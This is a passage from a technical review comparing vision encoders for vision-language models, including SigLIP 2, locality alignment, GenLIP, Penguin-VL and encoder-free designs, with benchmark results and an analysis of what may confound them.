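The gains were smaller on other spatial tests. With the 400-million-parameter encoders at 224 pixels, the error in estimating indoor depth from frozen features fell from 0.576 with SigLIP to 0.493 with SigLIP 2. The score for labelling each pixel with an object category rose from 37.6 to 41.8 on one dataset. The error in estimating which way indoor surfaces face fell from 25.9 to 24.9 degrees, but the original CLIP's error was lower still, at 24.3 degrees.

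### Smaller gains inside a VLM

Tschannen and colleagues also connected frozen encoders to a 2-billion-parameter language model, trained it on 50 million examples and fine-tuned the resulting VLM on individual datasets. SigLIP 2 did better overall than SigLIP at every encoder size and resolution they compared. In contrast, Maniadis Metaxas, Bulat and colleagues (2026) state in *UltraViT* that the two encoders perform very similarly after LLaVA-style fine-tuning, citing an earlier comparison rather than a test of their own.

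Other comparisons suggest that SigLIP 2 improves modestly on SigLIP. It scored 2 points higher at 384 pixels in tests by Fan and colleagues. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) put frozen "Large" versions of both into a LLaVA-type VLM, which averaged 51.8 percent over 16 benchmarks with SigLIP 2 and 49.6 percent with SigLIP. Averaging their scores by category gives a gain of 5.0 points on text and charts and 3.5 on vision-centric tasks, but almost none on general questions or knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if SigLIP had been losing visual detail or making it hard to use.

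The 19-point gain in localization from frozen features is much larger than the gain of 2 to 5 points on VLM benchmarks. These benchmarks rarely test whether a model can give the position of a box, and the language model may also not use some of the improved features.

### Locality alignment

A patch token should ideally represent what is at its own position, but self-attention can fill it with information from the whole image. *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* (Covert, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains an existing encoder further to correct this, without captions or labels.

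They start with two copies of the encoder and freeze one as a teacher. The teacher receives the image x with some patches blanked out by a mask m, and produces f(m(x)). The trainable copy g receives the whole image, and the same mask then sets its patch tokens at the hidden positions to zero. From the remaining tokens, a small decoder h has to reproduce the teacher's output:

L = average of ‖h(m(g(x))) − f(m(x))‖²

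If the mask hides a dog but leaves the sky visible, the teacher's output contains nothing about the dog. Any information about the dog that the sky's patch tokens carry can't help the decoder and may mislead it. The loss therefore rewards tokens that describe their own part of the image.

Covert and colleagues trained for five passes over 12.6 million images, using less than 1 percent of the compute of CLIP's or SigLIP's original training. They then used a probe to predict which objects each patch contained. For a small CLIP model, the probe's average recall (the share of objects it found) rose from 44.6 to 46.3 percent. Recall for objects anywhere in the image also rose, from 52.6 to 54.6 percent. The original encoder was the teacher, so the training target contained only what it could already recognize. The gains therefore suggest that the original encoder could recognize local content,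 but its patch tokens made that content hard to read out.

In VLMs built with the Prismatic recipe, locality alignment improved most scores for both CLIP and SigLIP, especially for locating objects, counting and answering questions about spatial relations. But the gains required using the trained decoder h as the connector. With the usual two-layer connector, the aligned encoder did slightly worse than the original. Covert and colleagues suggest that the new training compresses information into a form harder for the language model to use, and that the decoder makes it accessible again. Adding DINOv2 sometimes improved localization and counting more than locality alignment did, but it could harm text reading, while locality alignment did not.

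### Training the encoder to write captions

Fang and colleagues removed the contrastive loss entirely. Their encoder, GenLIP, is one transformer that receives an image's patches followed by its caption. Image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, while each text token can attend only to the image and the earlier text. The transformer learns to predict each caption token t from the image I and the tokens before it:

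L = −Σₖ log P(tₖ | I, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

After training, a VLM uses only the image encoder, without a text encoder or separate decoder to do part of the processing.

In an early version, attention concentrated on the first image token, and a few tokens came to summarize the whole image. The model could then predict the text from those few tokens, so predicting text doesn't by itself make every patch token keep local detail. Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by multiplying each attention output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. With the gate, a probe on the features classified at least 83.1 percent of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 76.2 percent without it.

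GenLIP's closest comparison with contrastive training used 2 billion samples from the same captioned dataset and encoders of similar size. In a VLM, GenLIP averaged 57.2 over 14 benchmarks, SigLIP 54.4, and OpenVision 2, which learns captioning through a separate decoder, 55.9. GenLIP led SigLIP by 4 points on documents and text but by less than 2 on general questions, even though SigLIP got an extra short round of training at higher resolution. However, GenLIP also differs from SigLIP in its attention gates and position encoding, so the change of loss may not explain the whole lead. The comparison included no vision-centric benchmarks.

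Fang and colleagues included vision-centric tasks when they compared the finished GenLIP with SigLIP 2. The table shows the average of four benchmarks for each category.

| Encoder size | Text and charts: SigLIP 2 | Text and charts: GenLIP | Vision-centric: SigLIP 2 | Vision-centric: GenLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 43.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| 0.4 billion | 45.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
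| 1 billion | 46.2 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 51.0 |

GenLIP was clearly better than SigLIP 2 at reading text, but about equal on vision-centric tasks except at the largest size. On the 150 CLIP-blind pairs in the MMVP benchmark, it got one more pair right than SigLIP 2 at the smallest size, three fewer at the middle size and five more at the largest. If the contrastive loss were the main reason that encoders miss the differences between paired images, replacing it should have helped more.

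SigLIP 2 and GenLIP were trained on different data. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion samples with web captions, and GenLIP on 8 billion with machine-written captions, followed by 39 million images with long captions at varied resolutions. Before that last stage, GenLIP's average over 14 benchmarks was lower than SigLIP 2's at every model size, for example 58.9 against 60.6 at the middle size. Its lead over SigLIP 2 therefore depends on the longer captions, the higher resolution or both.

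### What a captioning loss can reward

By the chain rule, GenLIP's loss for a whole caption T is −log P(T | I). Its average is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution of captions for each image, p(T | I). The same distribution determines the ideal contrastive score. If a level photo of a street and a tilted one have the same caption probabilities, neither loss rewards the encoder for distinguishing them.

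The losses differ in how they reward details that captions mention. Take the caption "a brown dog on a beach, facing left". If no other caption in the batch mentions a brown dog on a beach, a contrastive encoder can find the match without the direction, so learning the direction hardly lowers its loss. A model that predicts the caption word by word has to predict "left" or "right". If both are equally likely, ignoring the direction adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to its loss each time. Word-by-word prediction also uses all the patch tokens, so the model doesn't have to fit the whole image into one pooled embedding.

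Longer captions should therefore help a captioning encoder more than a contrastive one, which may use only the summary in the first sentence. GenLIP's final stage doesn't isolate this effect because it changed both the captions and the resolution. The RefCOCO results are more direct evidence that the content of the text matters, since captioning alone gave the lowest score and captioning with box coordinates in the text gave the highest. With positions in the text, training rewarded the encoder for representing them, but it still didn't reward representing anything the text left out.

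### Starting the encoder from a language model

In *Penguin-VL*, Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2026) argue that contrastive training suppresses fine detail, and start their encoder from Qwen3-0.6B, a text-only language model. They let its tokens attend in both directions, add two-dimensional position information, and remove the parts that are unnecessary for images, which leaves about 400 million parameters. They then train the encoder and connector to help a frozen language model predict text about images.

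In the first stage, the encoder also learns to match a teacher encoder's features. Two losses compare the size and direction of the vectors. A third, the relation loss, compares how similar the patches are to each other in the two encoders. In a small training run, adding the relation loss to the other two raised the average over five VLM benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.6 percent.

The full comparison used the same language model and the same final training data for every encoder.

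| Encoder | Extra training in the study | Average | Chart questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, original resolution | None | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| SigLIP 2, original resolution | 240 million samples | 39.2 | 25.5 |
| SigLIP 2, variable resolution | 240 million samples | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL's encoder | None | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| Penguin | 240 million samples | 49.3 | 55.0 |

With matched extra training and variable resolution, Penguin led SigLIP 2 by 3.4 points. Changing SigLIP 2's resolution made a bigger difference of 6.7 points. Compared with the off-the-shelf SigLIP 2, Penguin would have appeared to lead by 17 points.

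Even the 3.4 points are hard to attribute to avoiding contrastive training, because Penguin learned to reproduce the features of a teacher that is a further-trained SigLIP encoder. Those features came from contrastive training on billions of images, which aren't included in Penguin's 240 million samples. The SigLIP 2 model in the comparison was the variant for flexible image sizes, which Tschannen and colleagues trained without self-distillation or masked prediction, so the study doesn't test whether those two losses would have closed the gap.

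Starting from a language model may not be what helps either, since any advantage from the starting weights could plausibly fade, or reverse, with more data. In runs with 24 million samples, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the average from 31.3 percent with random starting weights to 34.6 percent. Fang and colleagues started from the same language model but trained on 1 billion samples, and got a lower average than with random weights, 54.8 against 56.0. They suggest that a language model may bring shortcuts that help it predict text without learning robust visual features. The two training recipes also differ in other ways, so the amount of data may not explain the different results.

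Maniadis Metaxas and colleagues also got better results after moving away from contrastive training. With their small encoder, accuracy on document questions was 58.9 percent when the encoder was trained with SigLIP's loss and 67.5 percent when it was trained to imitate the patch features of a large teacher model. Training the encoder further through a frozen language model raised accuracy to 71.8 percent, but this step also added 85 million training examples, so some of that gain may come from the extra data.

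### Feeding patches to the language model

An encoder-free VLM cuts the image into patches and maps their pixel values directly into the language model's input space, often with a single matrix. The language model has to learn to process the image in its own layers. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a matrix can preserve all of them if the model's vectors are at least that long. This design avoids any loss in a separate encoder but gives up everything such an encoder has learned.

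Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measure how much such a model gets from the image. They compute its loss on the same text three times, with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled and with a uniform grey image. They call the total improvement from grey to real the visual information gain, and divide it in two:

global information = loss with grey image − loss with shuffled image
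layout information = loss with shuffled image − loss with real image

Global information comes from what the patches contain, such as colours and textures, regardless of their order. Layout information, such as the order of letters on a page, depends on how the patches are arranged.

Ge and colleagues trained a language model with 323 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, once with a matrix for the patches and once with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. These are the losses on documents, in nats (units based on natural logarithms) per text token:

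| Image | Matrix only | Frozen SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real | 1.52 | 0.92 |

The model with SigLIP 2 got 0.70 nats of layout information, and the encoder-free model got 0.06. When the answer contained digits that had to be read from a document, the image raised accuracy from 62.4 to 89.9 percent with SigLIP 2. Without an encoder, the image raised accuracy by only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points across four model sizes.

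After the patches were shuffled, the two models' losses differed by at most 0.04 nats on five of six image types. Ge and colleagues conclude that layout accounts for the encoder's net advantage. However, SigLIP 2 never learned to process shuffled images, so shuffling may also disrupt how it represents colours and textures and hide any advantage it has in representing them.

An encoder can't add information to the pixels, so SigLIP 2's advantage must come from making the layout much easier for a small language model to use than it is in raw pixels. This means an encoder trained largely on captions can preserve layout well enough for reading.

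Substitutes that took less compute didn't provide the same benefit. In a smaller model, doubling the document text per training token left layout information on documents at 0.04 nats, and smaller patches lowered it to 0.01. SigLIP 2's architecture with random weights gave 0.007 nats after 8 billion tokens, compared with 0.47 for the pretrained version. Training only on captioned photos raised layout information on such photos from less than 0.2 to 0.33 nats but left it at about zero on documents. Those captions didn't require the model to learn to read pages, though it also saw no documents during training.

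Larger encoder-free models do learn to use layout. On the same documents, Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information for Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, and 0.65 to 0.82 for recent VLMs with encoders. LLaVA-1.5 got only 0.19, but much of a document's text is too small to read at its 336-pixel resolution. Layout information in Mono-InternVL rose from 0.27 nats after its first training stage to 0.72 in the final model. Mono-InternVL and NEO started from pretrained language models and trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, compared with fewer than 20 million in Ge and colleagues' training experiments.

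Researchers disagree about whether a separate encoder has an advantage beyond its pretraining. Ge and colleagues cite a scaling study by Shukor and colleagues that found no advantage when models with and without an encoder were both trained from scratch. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that encoder-free models do worse than models with an encoder trained from scratch, even with 0.4 billion parameters added to match the encoder's size. According to Ge and colleagues, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) found that encoder-free models start behind models with pretrained encoders but improve faster with more computation. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), which studies two encoder-free models, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, describes it as still unclear whether the design has inherent performance advantages.

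Even without the encoder, text still influences what a model learns to represent from an image. Ge and colleagues computed the training loss only on text tokens, so their models, like GenLIP, were not directly trained to represent anything that didn't help predict the text.

### Encoders in released VLMs

Open-weight VLMs differ in their encoders and in how those encoders are trained. Gemma 3's developers fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder on visual assistant tasks before freezing it (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma 4 family has two encoder sizes, both frozen during pre-training, and one model without an encoder. Zhang and colleagues train Penguin-VL's encoder together with the language model during the main pre-training stage.

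| VLM | Vision encoder | During VLM training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) | SigLIP, 400 million parameters | Frozen |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 150 million parameters | Frozen in pre-training |
| Larger Gemma 4 models, except 12B | 550 million parameters | Frozen in pre-training |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | – |
| Qwen3-VL | Started from SigLIP 2 | Trained further |
| Penguin-VL | Started from Qwen3-0.6B | Trained further |

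Karamcheti and colleagues found that continuing to train the encoder made their VLMs worse, but they had only 665,000 instruction examples. Penguin-VL's main pre-training stage alone used about 121 million samples, including 7.7 million that link descriptions to boxes in the image. At that scale, an encoder gets far more training on where things are than it would from web captions.
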